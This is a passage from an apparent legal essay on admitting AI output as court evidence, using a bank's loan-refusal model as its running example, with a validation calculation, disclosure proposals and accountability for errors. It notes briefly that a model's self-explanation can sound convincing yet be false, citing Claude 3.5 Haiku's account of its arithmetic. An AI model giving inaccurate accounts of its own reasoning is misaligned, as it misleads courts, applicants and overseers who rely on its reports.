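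The draft note that accompanies the rule is still a useful guide to what a court might want. According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability hasn't been shown. The note oddly attributes the lack of an explanation to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". Developers of LLMs know how they trained them but can't work out the method from the resulting parameters. The note's remedy, which fits LLMs well, is for an expert to describe the training and present validation studies with a low error rate.

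A model's self-explanation would contribute very little to such a case. Suppose the bank offers its model's statement that it refused the applicant because her debt payments were 37.5% of her income. That statement is also a model output, and the parties dispute its reliability. It could sound convincing in court and still be false, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1.

The statement could help the bank on narrower points. It shows what the bank had in front of it when it wrote the notice, which may bear on whether the bank acted in good faith. The court could also use it to find figures on the application form, but the evidence would then be the form rather than the statement.

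The model's explanation could do the bank more harm than good. If the model cited debts in one run and length of residence in the next, the applicant could use the contradiction to attack both statements. The draft note predicts that opponents will attack AI output in this way, as they would a witness who had changed her story.

The bank might try to validate the explanations in bulk. An independent expert could take 100 refusals and re-run each with the stated reason changed. Even if the model's stated reason proved correct every time, the true failure rate $p$ might not be zero. The highest rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is given by

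$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.03$$

A failure rate of up to about 3% would be respectable evidence that the model's explanations are generally right, if the tested applications resembled the one before the court. But an expert who could run that study could also re-run the application itself with a different postcode, and the court would learn much more from that.

To challenge the bank's evidence, the applicant needs access to the system. Furman's committee lists what a court should consider, including which records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can use the system. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts behind their evidence, according to *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (Legal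 500, 2026), by a member of the committee's AI subcommittee. The bank may know little about how its supplier trained the model, but it has the prompt. The applicant's lawyer would want to know whether that prompt told the model to "consider local conditions".

Access is of limited use without money and expertise. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes a California case, *Mendones*, in which the court found that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-altered evidence and dismissed their claim. The court also suspected many other exhibits but lacked the time, funding and technical skill to investigate them. That case concerned faked recordings, for which the US committee is drafting a separate rule, but an applicant without an expert would have the same difficulty investigating a bank's model.

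Bellin proposes instead to extend the rule against hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing framework to decide which ones to admit. The rule generally stops a witness from repeating what someone said outside court as proof that it is true. Furman's committee thought the rule was probably no help, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The two positions are closer than they seem, since Bellin wants to use the rule mainly to filter AI statements.

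Under his proposal, the answer given by the bank's model and the model's explanation would both be hearsay, so the explanation couldn't be used to support the answer unless it first passed the same test. Some traditional exceptions admit statements made in circumstances that leave little opportunity for invention, such as a shout at the moment of an accident. That rationale gives little support for trusting a reason that a model produces afterwards on request.

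### Who answers for a wrong justification

Courts look first to the person who submitted the text. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court already vouches for it under Rule 11 of the civil rules. Still, Magesh and colleagues note that by May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had issued their own orders telling lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Support for special rules has since weakened. Mondaq reports that the judges in Alexandria, Virginia, don't plan any such orders. According to Baker Botts, papers prepared for the civil rules committee in October 2026 advised against adding an AI certification to Rule 11 because judges already have the powers they need.

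This seems right for invented cases, since a lawyer who ignores her duty to read the authorities she cites would probably also sign another form without reading it.

Institutions answer for how their staff use language models. In 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, but the rulings were issued in the judges' names. In *Ayinde*, the English court called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures because guidance alone had not worked. Similarly, the bank owes the applicant accurate reasons in its notice even if a supplier's model wrote them.

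Suppliers are harder to hold to account because they haven't signed the filing, the ruling or the notice, though they may have obligations to their customers under a contract or the law on misleading advertising. LexisNexis said in 2024 that it promised hallucination-free links, "not perfection". Thomson Reuters refused the Stanford team access to Westlaw's tool three times and granted it only after the team had published its first results.

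A court can put indirect pressure on suppliers by refusing their models' output as evidence. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that hearings under a rule like 707 will require error rates, validation studies and details of the training data, which many companies are reluctant to reveal. If the supplier kept these secret, the bank would lose its evidence, but the supplier would lose nothing in the case. The bank's best chance to prevent this is before it buys the model, when it can still insist on a contract that requires the supplier to disclose this information.
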